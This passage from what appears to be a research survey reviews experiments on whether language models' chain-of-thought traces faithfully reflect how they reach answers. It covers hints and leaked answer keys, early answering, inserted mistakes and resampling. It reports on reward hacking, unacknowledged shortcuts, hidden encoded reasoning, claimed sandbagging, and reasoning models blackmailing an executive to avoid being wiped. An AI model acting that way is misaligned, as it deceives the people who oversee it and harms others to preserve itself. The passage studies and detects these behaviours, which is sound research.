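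A faithful@$k$ curve that rises with $k$ indicates that the model occasionally credits the hint on many items, and a flat curve indicates items on which it practically never does. For example, with ten items and 100 traces each, if the model credits the hint in a tenth of the traces for every item, faithful@1 is 0.1 and faithful@16 is above 0.8. If it instead credits the hint in every trace for one item and in no trace for the other nine, faithful@1 and faithful@16 are both 0.1.

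With the professor hint, gemma's average rose to nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the two Llama models' averages rose less and stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, the averages barely changed. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation, but not a data field or a mark beside an option, as worth acknowledging.

By their own reasoning, genuine unfaithfulness would produce a flat curve. So their defence of traces is strongest for the professor's opinion and weakest for the metadata field, which is the closest of the three hints to a leaked answer key.

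They also consider the objection that faithful@k just picks out the rare faithful trace. They reply that if mentions were random, the curves for all three hints would grow similarly. This isn't convincing, because random mentions would also produce a flat curve for metadata if the model mentioned it in almost no traces. Their abstract suggests that tight token limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness, but the experiment varied the number of traces and not their length. Chen and colleagues found that traces that left out the hint were longer on average than traces that mentioned it.

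An evaluator who reads one trace per item will see the hint mentioned only at the faithful@1 rate. She could improve her chances by running suspicious items many times and searching all the traces. For some models, this would work fairly well when the hint is a person's opinion but badly when it is an answer field.

### How much of the hint's effect passes through the trace

Zaman and Srivastava also applied causal mediation analysis to the hint. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the same question with the hint, $c$ the trace the model writes for $x$, and $c_h$ the trace it writes for $x_h$ without mentioning the hint. Let $p_h$ be the probability that the model then gives the hinted answer. The direct and indirect effects are:

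$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)]$$

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)]$$

The direct effect is the increase in the probability of the hinted answer when the hint is in the prompt but the trace comes from a run without it, and the indirect effect is the increase when the prompt omits the hint but the trace comes from a run with it. If the probability is 5% with neither the hint nor the hinted trace, 45% with only the hint and 35% with only the hinted trace, the direct effect is 40 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30.

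With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was larger for gemma on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. With the metadata hint, the direct effect generally dominated, as one would expect if the model can take the answer straight from the field. With black squares, a subtler cue, the indirect effect dominated.

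In one example, an OpenbookQA item asks what kind of electrical path a computer needs, and the correct answer is a closed one. Without a hint, the reasoning in the trace is that the path must be complete, or "closed", which is correct. With a metadata hint for "open", the reasoning is that electricity needs an unobstructed path, so the path must be open. The metadata doesn't appear in the trace, but the hint has changed the meaning of "open" in the argument.

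This trace also ends by naming the answer, as do the other examples in the paper. If the traces in the mediation analysis did the same, part of the indirect effect could come from the model copying the answer from that last line. A model that chose the hinted option immediately and then wrote a justification ending in it would also show an indirect effect. The analysis therefore shows that a hint can influence the answer through the trace, but it doesn't rule out post-hoc rationalization.

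A sizeable direct effect means that the prompt still influences the answer when the trace is held fixed, so these traces fail Jia and colleagues' completeness standard. Both sides can accept this, since Zaman and Srivastava claim only that an incomplete trace may still be faithful.

They repeated the experiments on two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, using OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. Qwen3-32B credited the hint somewhat more often, and its faithful@k rose for all three hint types, though less for the metadata and black-squares hints than for the professor hint. With the black-squares hint, 71 of its 116 usable flagged traces passed the filler test.

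The trace had much less effect with the metadata hint. Replacing the trace with dots changed Llama-3.3-70B's answer in only 1 of 659 flagged cases. For Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect was negative on both datasets. When the hint was removed from the prompt, the trace written under it made the hinted answer, which the model had given, less likely than the original trace did. When a field in the prompt contains the answer, the trace may play almost no part in producing the model's answer.

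### Nudged reasoning

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) looked for the point in a trace where a hint takes effect. They used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, meaning it was trained on R1's traces and answers. They gave it MMLU questions with a professor's remark favouring a wrong option, and found 40 on which the remark made the model choose that option at least 10 percentage points more often. For each, they picked one trace that reached the hinted option without mentioning the remark.

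They then pasted the first sentence of that trace into a prompt with the same question and no hint, and let the model finish the trace 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the whole trace, whereas it would have jumped at one sentence if the hint had worked through a single bad step. The model without the hint also did not immediately reject the reasoning it was given.

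Small biases can add up to a large one. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a 10% chance and each of 15 sentences multiplies its odds by 1.15. No single sentence raises the chance by more than about 4 points, yet the chance ends near 47%. A hint can bias which fact the model recalls, how it phrases a point, and whether it reconsiders. These models often begin to reconsider with the word "Wait", which appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint.

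Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They regard such a trace as a real but biased process, while other researchers regard it as a justification invented after the fact. The method Macar and colleagues used also partly addresses the objection about traces that end by naming the answer, because the share of hinted answers was already rising when they had pasted in only the earlier sentences.

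The evidence comes from one distilled model, one kind of hint and hand-picked traces. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025, *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*) give a reason to doubt that the evidence applies to all models. They took items where a hint, either a professor's opinion or a metadata field, had changed a model's answer, and tracked the probability of its final answer after each step of the trace. In small distilled models, the probability of the hinted answer often rose during the trace even when the trace never credited the hint.

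In models that had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning, by contrast, the probability of the hinted answer was high before the trace began and stayed high. This was true even when the trace credited the hint, so a mention doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning contributed much. Nudging therefore seems to describe some distilled models well, while the reasoning models in this experiment look closer to post-hoc rationalization.

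### What the omission means for a benchmark score

Evaluators want to know whether the model would have answered correctly without the hint, which is a narrower concern than that of either side in this dispute. A trace can affect the answer without helping them find out.

In another of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, an ARC-Easy item asks which elements lie to the right of the zigzag line in the periodic table. Without a hint, the trace reverses the two sides, and the model answers "metals". With black squares beside the correct option, the trace puts nonmetals on the right and the model answers correctly, but the trace does not mention the squares.

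If the model did use this trace to reach its answer, the trace would pass the filler test, and Zaman and Srivastava could fairly object to calling it false. But the evaluator would still credit the model with knowing a fact that it got wrong without help. For her purpose, it matters little whether the missing squares count as unfaithfulness or incompleteness.

The same holds for a shortcut that a model learns in training. Jia and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on arithmetic problems with usually reliable hints. The model increasingly followed the hints even when they were wrong, but still rarely mentioned them. Jia and colleagues call this a completeness failure, which is the milder description, but a reader of the traces would still have missed what the model had learned to do. Asking the model afterwards is unlikely to reveal the shortcut, since Hao and colleagues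 mostly got unrelated explanations even when the reason was written in the trace.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more useful test for this situation, which is whether a monitor (a person or model that reads the trace) detects the behaviour of interest more accurately than a simple baseline on new cases. In one of the paper's experiments, a monitor correctly separated answers that an authority's hint had changed from answers that the hint had not changed. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the experiment did not show that the trace had helped.

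That rule wouldn't help with a leaked answer key, because every correct answer matches the key whether or not the model used it. Evidence that the model used the key would have to come from elsewhere, such as the trace. In the experiments of Macar and colleagues, "Wait" appeared less often in traces produced with a hint, but an evaluator can see this only by comparing them with the same model's traces without the hint. If she finds the key in the prompt, she can delete it and make that comparison. If the model memorized the key in training, she can't, because she has no run without the key.

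## Experiments that cut the reasoning short

An evaluator who suspects that a model memorized an item has no clean run to compare it with, but she can still experiment on the trace through early answering. She cuts the trace off partway, makes the model answer at once, and checks whether the answer matches the one it gave after the full trace. If the model answers 24 hours to the tank problem before writing any reasoning, the derivation in the full trace probably did little to produce that answer. If it reaches 24 only after the last step, the answer depended on something in the trace.

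### Early answering on eight benchmarks

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues ran this test on a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to act as an assistant. The model predates reasoning models, and its chains of thought averaged only four sentences.

The researchers sampled 100 reasoning traces for each item in eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They cut each trace short after each sentence in turn, and also removed it entirely, and asked the model for its most likely answer each time. They then counted how often the answer at each cut matched the answer after the full trace.

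They summarized the match rates as an area over the curve (AOC). Let $m_j$ be the match rate when the model sees the first $j$ sentences of an $n$-sentence trace. If straight lines join neighbouring points (the trapezoid rule), the area is:

$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{m_{j-1}+m_j}{2}$$

Suppose a model's four-sentence traces give match rates of 40% with no sentences, 50% with one, 70% with two, 90% with three and 100% with all four. The averages of neighbouring rates are 45%, 60%, 80% and 95%. Their mean is 70%, so the area over the curve (AOC) is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. Lanham and colleagues calculated the AOC separately for each trace length and averaged the results, giving more weight to common lengths.

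The AOC is 0 if cutting the trace never changes the answer. It can't reach 1, because the last point is always 100% and a guess sometimes matches by luck. A model that guessed among five options until it saw the last of four sentences would score 0.70. The table shows the results and the gain in percentage points when the model wrote a trace.

| Benchmark | Content | Early-answering AOC | Accuracy without a trace | Gain with a trace |
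|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from China's civil service exam | 0.26 | 42% | +1.0 |
| MMLU | Academic and professional exam questions | 0.12 | 68% | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 71% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Factual questions that invite misconceptions | 0.11 | 59% | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 82% | +2.7 |
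| ARC Challenge | Harder grade-school science | 0.05 | 88% | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy | Grade-school science | 0.02 | 96% | +0.8 |

On the three science benchmarks, the trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA it did so more than 60% of the time, and the answer rarely settled before the last two sentences. The benchmarks ranked in almost the same order when the researchers inserted mistakes into the traces instead of cutting them short.

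### Why the AOC says little about the gain in accuracy

Lanham and colleagues found little correlation between how much a benchmark's answers depend on the trace and how much the trace improves accuracy. Although the correlation coefficient across all eight benchmarks is about 0.72, AQuA accounts for nearly all of the correlation. The coefficient for the other seven is about −0.10.

The main reason is that the AOC counts every changed answer, while the gain counts only the changes from wrong to right minus those from right to wrong. Suppose a model gets 42 of 100 logic questions right without a trace. With a trace, it changes 40 answers: 14 from wrong to right, 13 from right to wrong, and 13 from one wrong option to another. It now gets 43 right, a gain of one point, which is roughly the pattern in the LogiQA row. On HellaSwag, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

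The model's accuracy without a trace also limits how much it can gain from one. On ARC Easy, the gain could not have exceeded 4 points.

Comparing a model's scores with and without reasoning is therefore a poor way to find out whether its traces affect its answers, because a trace that leads to a wrong answer can be just as influential as one that leads to the right answer. Lanham and colleagues conclude that a trace may be faithful even on a task where it does not improve accuracy.

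### The same test on reasoning models

Reasoning models write far longer traces, so there are many more places to cut them. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut traces from four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B after every sentence and made the model answer at each point. They counted the items on which the answer never changed, from the empty trace to the complete one.

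The answer never changed on 50% to 68% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model. It never changed on 8% to 31% of mathematics problems with numeric answers, and on 87% to 99% of tasks that required picking one tool from a list. The paper's headline result, that Qwen3-4B's answer changes on 32% of queries, is an average over these different tasks, so it depends on how many queries come from each.

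Multiple-choice questions make it easier for an early answer to match the final one, partly because a model can guess from the options. Datta and colleagues cut the options in their benchmark questions to the correct answer and three others, so a blind guess would match the final answer a quarter of the time.

The forced answers were also unstable. On multiple-choice and numeric items, the answer typically changed and then reverted within a few sentences about three times per trace. When Datta and colleagues accepted a new answer only after it had lasted several sentences, the share of multiple-choice items with no change rose to between 59% and 73%.

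Even on harder benchmarks, including competition mathematics and the graduate-level GPQA, the models wrote 32% to 67% of their reasoning tokens after the last change of answer. Some of this text may be checking, though Datta and colleagues call it redundant. For example, a model that reaches 24 hours and then confirms that 24 × 10 = 240 keeps its answer, but the check could have caught a mistake. Cutting the trace can't distinguish a successful check from text that serves no purpose.

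A trace may also contain the answer long before it ends, in which case an early match might only show that the model can copy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested for this on models distilled from R1. At each cut they recorded the accuracy $a(r)$, where $r$ is the fraction of the trace the model could see. They also recorded $g(r)$, the share of correctly solved problems for which the right number already appeared in the visible part. Their score for correct answers that the model could not have copied is:

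$$\int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1-g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

For the 32-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems in English, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.75, and the score after discounting visible answers was 0.53, so most of the early success did not come from copying. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, these figures were 0.18 and 0.06. When the grade-school problems were in Swahili, the area under the accuracy curve fell to 0.38, although the mathematics was identical. How early a model can answer therefore depends on how well it understands the wording as well as on the problem.

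### Early answers as a sign of a shortcut

Lanham and colleagues used early answering to describe whole benchmarks. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Wang, Joshi and colleagues adapted it to detect reward hacking in single responses. Reward hacking is when a model earns reward during training by exploiting a flaw in the task or the checker. They reasoned that a model will exploit a flaw when doing so is easier than solving the task, so it should be able to earn the reward with very little of its trace.

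TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) cuts a reasoning trace at several percentages of its length and forces the model to answer at each cut. For mathematics, it samples five answers per cut and records the share that earns the reward. The TRACE score is the area under the resulting curve, so a high score means the model reached its answer early, whereas a high AOC means the opposite. TRACE classifies a response as a shortcut if its score exceeds the same model's average before training.

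Wang and colleagues deliberately built flaws into mathematics and programming tasks. In one mathematics setting, the prompt began with the correct answer, made to look like a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. For programming tasks, they either put a solution in the prompt with an instruction not to use it, or had the checker accept any program containing the word "else". They trained small models on these tasks with reinforcement learning until the models earned more reward than models trained on tasks without the flaws.

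The researchers used experiments to label the responses. When the prompt contained the answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and counted the original response as a shortcut if the model then failed. When the checker was flawed, they marked the response again with a sound one.

One problem asks how many triangles formed from the corners of a cube are irregular, and the prompt begins with "24", the correct answer. In its trace, the model first reaches a different number and then corrects it to 24, which looks like careful work. But when the researchers made the model answer before finishing its reasoning, it gave 24 long before the point of the correction. Without 24 in the prompt, it answered 48 and made no such correction.

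The researchers compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger Qwen model that read each response and judged whether it solved the problem honestly. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that are flagged. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. On mathematics problems with the answer in the prompt, TRACE scored near 1.0 and the monitor about 0.7 at detecting a trained 3-billion-parameter model's shortcuts. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1. The monitor mostly relied on logical errors in the reasoning, so it missed shortcuts when the reasoning looked sound.

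TRACE scores could also help an evaluator find a leak she doesn't know about. Wang and colleagues trained a model on data in which the problem number was the answer for about a quarter of the problems. They sorted the responses into two groups by TRACE score alone and asked a language model how the groups differed, and it identified the problem numbers. They describe this as unsupervised discovery, but they told the language model in the prompt that the shortcut cases typically had hints at the beginning of the question, a clue that an evaluator looking for an unknown flaw could not supply.

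TRACE has a more serious limitation for benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions, or on logic puzzles with a limited set of answers, relied less on their traces, probably because they could guess from the candidates. An early answer on such problems is therefore not good evidence of a shortcut. Many benchmarks use multiple choice, and Datta and colleagues' results suggest that most such items would look suspicious. A model that habitually writes long traces for easy problems would also score high. Wang and colleagues propose measuring this habit on problems known to be free of flaws, but they did not test the correction.

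### Premature commitment

TRACE needs a checker to decide whether each early answer earns the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, removed this requirement by measuring how strongly the model favours any answer at all. Their framework, ConfLens, stops the trace after each step, inserts the marker that opens the final answer, and looks at the probabilities $p_i$ of all possible next tokens. The confidence at that step is the negative entropy:

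$$C = \sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If four tokens are equally likely, $C$ is about −1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, $C$ is about −0.17. The detection score is the area under the curve of $C$ over the whole trace. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the method can also be used when the shortcut leads to a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested three settings:

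- **Explicit hint.** The prompt says that a Stanford professor favours an answer, which is the correct one. The model has had no special training.
- **Implicit hint.** The correct answer appears as the question's index number, or at the start of a programming prompt. The model has learned to use such hints through reinforcement learning.
- **Reward bias.** The model has trained with a faulty checker, which accepts any multiple of 5 in mathematics and any answer containing a "2" in programming.

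A response counted as a shortcut if it passed with the hint or the faulty checker but failed once the hint was removed or a sound checker was restored. This label gives an evaluator the information she wants, but it does not always show what the model did. If a model copies the hint on a problem it could have solved anyway, the response still counts as faithful.

In the shortcut responses, confidence tended to be high from the early steps, which Zhang and colleagues call premature commitment. In the faithful ones, it rose gradually during the reasoning. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B. The monitor, GPT-4o, read only the model's written response.

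| Task and setting | GPT-4o monitor | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, explicit hint | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, implicit hint | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics, reward bias | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Programming, explicit hint | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Programming, implicit hint | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Programming, reward bias | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Results were broadly similar on two other models of about the same size, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. ConfLens was also about fifteen times faster than TRACE because it does not sample several answers at each step.

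The comparison somewhat favors ConfLens. Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds for ConfLens and TRACE to maximize F1 on labelled examples, which an evaluator facing an unknown shortcut would not have. They also asked GPT-4o whether the response used information missing from the question, but their prompt did not include the question. And F1 depends on the proportion of responses that use shortcuts. If half did, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67, more than GPT-4o scored in any row.

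The explicit-hint rows matter most for auditing a benchmark, because a leaked answer key usually reaches a model that wasn't trained to exploit that leak. ConfLens has its smallest advantage over the monitor in these rows. The chance that it ranks a random shortcut response above a random faithful one was 0.78 for mathematics and 0.64 for programming, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Even for models trained on implicit hints, detection was harder when they were only beginning to use the hints.

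One implicit-hint example shows why reading a trace may not be enough. The model must find how many students take only mathematics in a class of 93, where 70 take mathematics, 54 take a language and everyone takes at least one of the two. With the hint, it correctly derives 39. Without the hint, it writes the same derivation and reaches 39 again, but then switches to 28 on the grounds that 28 fits "typical problem constraints and options". The original derivation was correct, but the model evidently didn't need it to settle on an answer and could not be relied on to follow it.

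Zhang and colleagues also asked the model how likely its reasoning was to succeed. With explicit hints, it usually reported lower confidence in shortcut responses than in faithful ones. They interpret this as sandbagging, meaning that the model deliberately understated its confidence. A simpler explanation is that they asked the model to judge whether the partial reasoning was sound, and the reasoning in shortcut responses is probably worse. By their definition, these responses come from problems the model fails without help.

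### What an early or late answer leaves open

A model that solves the tank problem with an empty trace may have memorized the item, read the answer key in the header, or worked out the net rate internally, and the curve is flat in all three cases. Liu and colleagues found some memorization in their grade-school problems, but concluded that it did not explain all the early answers in languages with plentiful training data.

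A forced answer is only indirect evidence of what the model has settled on, because it shows what the model would answer if interrupted, a situation that may be rare in its training. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examines models' internal states instead, and reports that in nine open-weight models the most common mismatch was a trace that continued after the model had committed to an answer.

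An answer that appears only late in the trace is better evidence that the trace mattered, but it does not show that the trace is truthful. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning that affects the answer has fewer ways to be unfaithful but can still be unfaithful. Suppose the model makes an arithmetic mistake, reaches 34 hours, consults the answer key in the header and writes "Let me recheck: 24". An early-answering test would produce the correct answer only at the end, as it would for honest work, and the trace would not mention the key.

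Jia and colleagues distinguish whether a trace is necessary from whether it is complete. Cutting the trace tests only whether it is necessary. To test whether it is complete, they keep the trace and mask the model's attention to the prompt, so that the answer can draw only on the trace.

Cutting the reasoning short also removes several things at once. Without the last two sentences of the tank derivation, the model loses the net rate, the division, the written answer and some room for further computation. If its answer changes, the experimenter knows that something in those sentences mattered, but not whether it was the arithmetic.

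## Experiments that insert mistakes, reword steps or remove them

An experimenter can test whether the arithmetic mattered by changing one number and keeping the earlier steps the same. If the tank derivation has the drain removing 20 litres an hour instead of 30, a model that uses its written steps should answer 12 hours instead of 24.

### Inserting a mistake

Lanham and colleagues ran this test with the same model and benchmarks as their early-answering test. They had a second model rewrite one sentence of a trace to contain a mistake. They discarded everything after that sentence and let the original model finish the trace and answer.

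In one AQuA item, 30% of Huhulians, an invented people, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the share of all Huhulians who have at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. The edit changed 24% to 20%. The model continued from the wrong figure and got 6%, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

Lanham and colleagues use this item to illustrate that the model often picks the option closest to its result, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had picked the closest option, it would have kept its original answer, and the test would have recorded no effect even though the mistake had gone into the calculation. Multiple-choice items can therefore hide small errors.

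The table gives the area over the curve (AOC) for inserted mistakes. As with early answering, a higher value means the answer changed more often.

| Benchmark | AOC, inserted mistakes | Increase over early answering |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.52 | +0.08 |
| LogiQA | 0.31 | +0.05 |
| HellaSwag | 0.23 | +0.11 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | +0.09 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.20 | +0.09 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.15 | +0.08 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.11 | +0.06 |
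| ARC Easy | 0.07 | +0.05 |

The model kept its original answer in roughly half of the AQuA cases and about 93% of the ARC Easy cases, averaged over the position of the mistake.

The area over the curve (AOC) is higher for added mistakes than for early answering on every benchmark. A mistake can pull the model towards a wrong option, whereas cutting the reasoning short only leaves it with less to work from. Chance may also contribute, because the model wrote a new ending after each mistake, and a new ending sometimes leads to a different answer even when nothing is wrong with the beginning. However, Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to a fifth of the edits may have given the model no reason to change its answer.

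### When the answer survives the mistake

If the answer follows the mistake, the model probably used the altered text. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Suppose the tank trace has the drain removing 20 litres an hour and the model still answers 24. It may have settled on 24 from the start and ignored the trace, or it may have detected the error and worked around it. If it continues "Wait, 240 ÷ 8 is 30", the correction is visible. If it instead continues "The net gain is 10 litres an hour", it has corrected the error silently, leaving a step in the trace that does not follow from the one before.

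Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, looked for such silent corrections in 12 open-weight reasoning models. For each of 7,186 items in seven tasks, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a subtly flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed the argument at the start of the model's trace, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They counted only cases where the argument opposed the answer the model's own reasoning had favoured.

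o3 then labelled which answer each part of the response supported: the trace, any explanation after it, and the final answer. To count as faithful, a response could not change sides without identifying what was wrong with the earlier text. The planted argument also had to change the conclusion of either the trace or the answer. By this standard, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful, mostly because the model changed sides without explanation after the planted argument.

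The 49.7% includes every way of failing the test, not only silent correction, and most readers would call some of that behaviour faithful. For example, a model that points out the flaw and returns to its original answer fails, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed from the run without the planted argument.

Only 24% of cases in programming and 28% in mathematics were faithful, compared with 70% for legal decisions. Han and colleagues suggest that a mathematical error must be corrected before the model can finish, which creates more occasions for silent correction, while a legal question allows several defensible arguments. If so, silent correction will be most common on items with one answer that a program can check, the kind benchmark builders like best.

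The models also switched options at different points. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral often switched immediately after the planted argument. Models from the Qwen and R1 families more often switched later, between their own new reasoning and the explanation or answer that followed, so their reasoning supported one option and their final answer was another.

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, separated open corrections from cases where the model carried on without comment. They inserted a step that misstated the answer options, either by moving each option to the next letter or by corrupting the option the model had chosen. In the tank problem, the inserted step might list 24 hours as option C instead of B. They would count a model as faithful if it followed this step and concluded C, or if it openly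 corrected the step and concluded B.

On GPQA, the six open-weight models tested behaved faithfully in 46% to 58% of cases on average. On 88 factual questions from MMLU, the range was 49% to 68%. When models openly corrected an error, their conclusions matched that response more often than when they silently accepted the error. A model that continues past an error without comment may therefore not have relied on it.

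The wording of the inserted step also mattered. On GPQA, the models handled the shifted letters faithfully in 29% to 46% of cases when the step read as an ordinary continuation, and in 40% to 69% when it read as a second thought, of the kind that begins with "Wait". The models seem to ignore some ordinary steps and continue their earlier reasoning.

Xiong and colleagues also changed the conclusion at the end of the trace, either by asserting a different answer or by having GPT-4o-mini write a justification for one. The justified version is the better test, because a model that ignores a bare assertion may be following the argument before it. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, adopted the justified conclusion in only 21% of GPQA cases.

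The models could also change their answers after the trace had ended. Xiong and colleagues compared the answer a model gave immediately after an altered trace with the one it gave after the same trace and a written explanation. On GPQA, the two differed in 16% to 51% of cases, depending on the model. They would probably differ less often after an unaltered trace, but an evaluator who reads only the trace can miss reasoning in the explanation that decided the answer.

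### Rewording the steps

A trace could also affect the answer through something other than its meaning. A model might learn to carry information in its choice of words or punctuation that helps it reach the right answer but that no reader can see. Training could encourage this if it rewards short responses or penalizes certain kinds of reasoning.

To test for such encoded reasoning, Lanham and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the beginning of each trace. The paraphrasing model did not see the question, so it could not improve the argument. The original model then continued from the paraphrase and answered. They did not paraphrase complete traces, because a trace usually ends by stating its answer, which a paraphrase would preserve.

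Accuracy with paraphrased traces closely matched accuracy with the original wording on almost all the benchmarks, however much of the trace was paraphrased. Information hidden in the wording was therefore unlikely to account for the gains from writing a trace. But on seven of the eight benchmarks, writing a trace had raised accuracy by less than 5 points or lowered it, so there was little gain to explain. The result is most informative on AQuA, where the gain was 15 points.

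The test also can't show that a trace describes how the model actually reached its answer. If a model copied 24 from a leaked answer key and wrote the tank derivation to support it, a paraphrase would keep the derivation and the model would still answer 24. The test rules out one way a readable trace could mislead, in one model from 2023. Reasoning models are trained differently, so the result may not apply to them.

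### Text the model would not have written

Each of these experiments puts text the model did not produce into a trace. If the model would never have written that text at that point, its reaction may be weak evidence of how it treats its own reasoning.

Macar and colleagues measured how much this matters, using a scenario in which a model acts as a company's email assistant. The emails show that an executive is about to have the model wiped and that he is having an affair. Reasoning models sometimes decide to blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from a different run of the same model.

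None of these insertions changed the rate of blackmail much. The researchers then had the model write many possible next sentences at the chosen point, and inserted those that expressed the same kind of doubt or concern. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed in 24.5% of the blackmail cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own sentences. A similar scenario about whistleblowing showed the same pattern.

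If this also holds for benchmark items, experiments with inserted mistakes will underestimate how much models depend on their traces. But the two scenarios concern decisions, and a wrong number in a derivation may be harder to ignore than an out-of-place moral concern. Xiong and colleagues found that models handled inserted steps about equally faithfully whether the surrounding trace was their own or came from another model, although in both cases the model had not written the inserted step itself.

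Closed models are also harder to test because their developers' safeguards can prevent outsiders from editing the trace. When Han and colleagues put the flawed argument into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as a message from the user.

### Resampling from a step

Resampling avoids foreign text by having the model continue its own trace many times from a chosen point. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used it to measure how much each sentence $S$ affects the final answer. They generated 100 continuations from just before the sentence and 100 from just after it. From the runs that started before the sentence, they kept those in which the model wrote a sentence $T$ with a different meaning in its place. The importance of $S$ is then:

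$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

Here $p(A')$ is the distribution of final answers without the sentence, and $p(A)$ is the distribution with it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If a model answers 19 in 90% of runs with the sentence and in 50% without it, and answers 20 in the rest, the sentence's importance is about 0.51.

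The researchers applied this measure to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They used ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that went back on an earlier step, mattered more than calculations and recalled facts.

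Early answering gave a different result. When Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer after each sentence, calculations appeared to matter most. A plan often makes the calculations that follow almost inevitable, but it can't improve a forced answer until the model has done those calculations.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In the thirteenth sentence of its reasoning, the model decided to convert the number to decimal instead. From that sentence on, its continuations were far more likely to end at the correct answer, 19, although it had not yet calculated anything. Forcing the model to answer at the same point did not reveal this change.

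Resampling is limited too, because it can only explore what the model is likely to write. If the model never gets the drain's rate wrong, sampling more continuations will not show how it would handle a trace with the wrong rate. Inserting the mistake can test that, but it relies on text the model would not have produced.

### Removing a step

Deleting a step creates a different problem, because the model may write it again. Without the sentence about the net gain of 10 litres an hour, a model would probably work out the net gain in the next line, so an unchanged answer would not show that the step was unnecessary.

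When a sentence is replaced, its content can return later in the trace. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the content no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the trace. They called the number of attempts this took the sentence's resilience, and then measured how the outcome had changed. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Removing sentences that set out the plan had more effect. When the researchers instead replaced each sentence once and allowed its content to return, all types of sentence seemed about equally important.

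In this scenario, the sentences about self-preservation seem to have been closer to commentary on a decision that depended on other steps, though a reader would probably take them as the model's motive.

Another way to remove a step is to make the model forget it without changing the text, as Zaman and Srivastava did in their unlearning test. Tutek and colleagues proposed this technique, called FUR, in 2025.

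Unlearning a step avoids inserting text the model didn't write, but the altered model may be as unnatural as an altered trace, since forgetting the step can also change its answers to other questions. Zaman and Srivastava's version compares answers given without a trace, so it can detect whether the model's stored knowledge of a step contributes to an answer, but not whether the model needed to write the step down. The model may also have no stored knowledge to forget when a step is an intermediate result for one item, like the 10 litres in the tank problem.

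### Judged and measured importance

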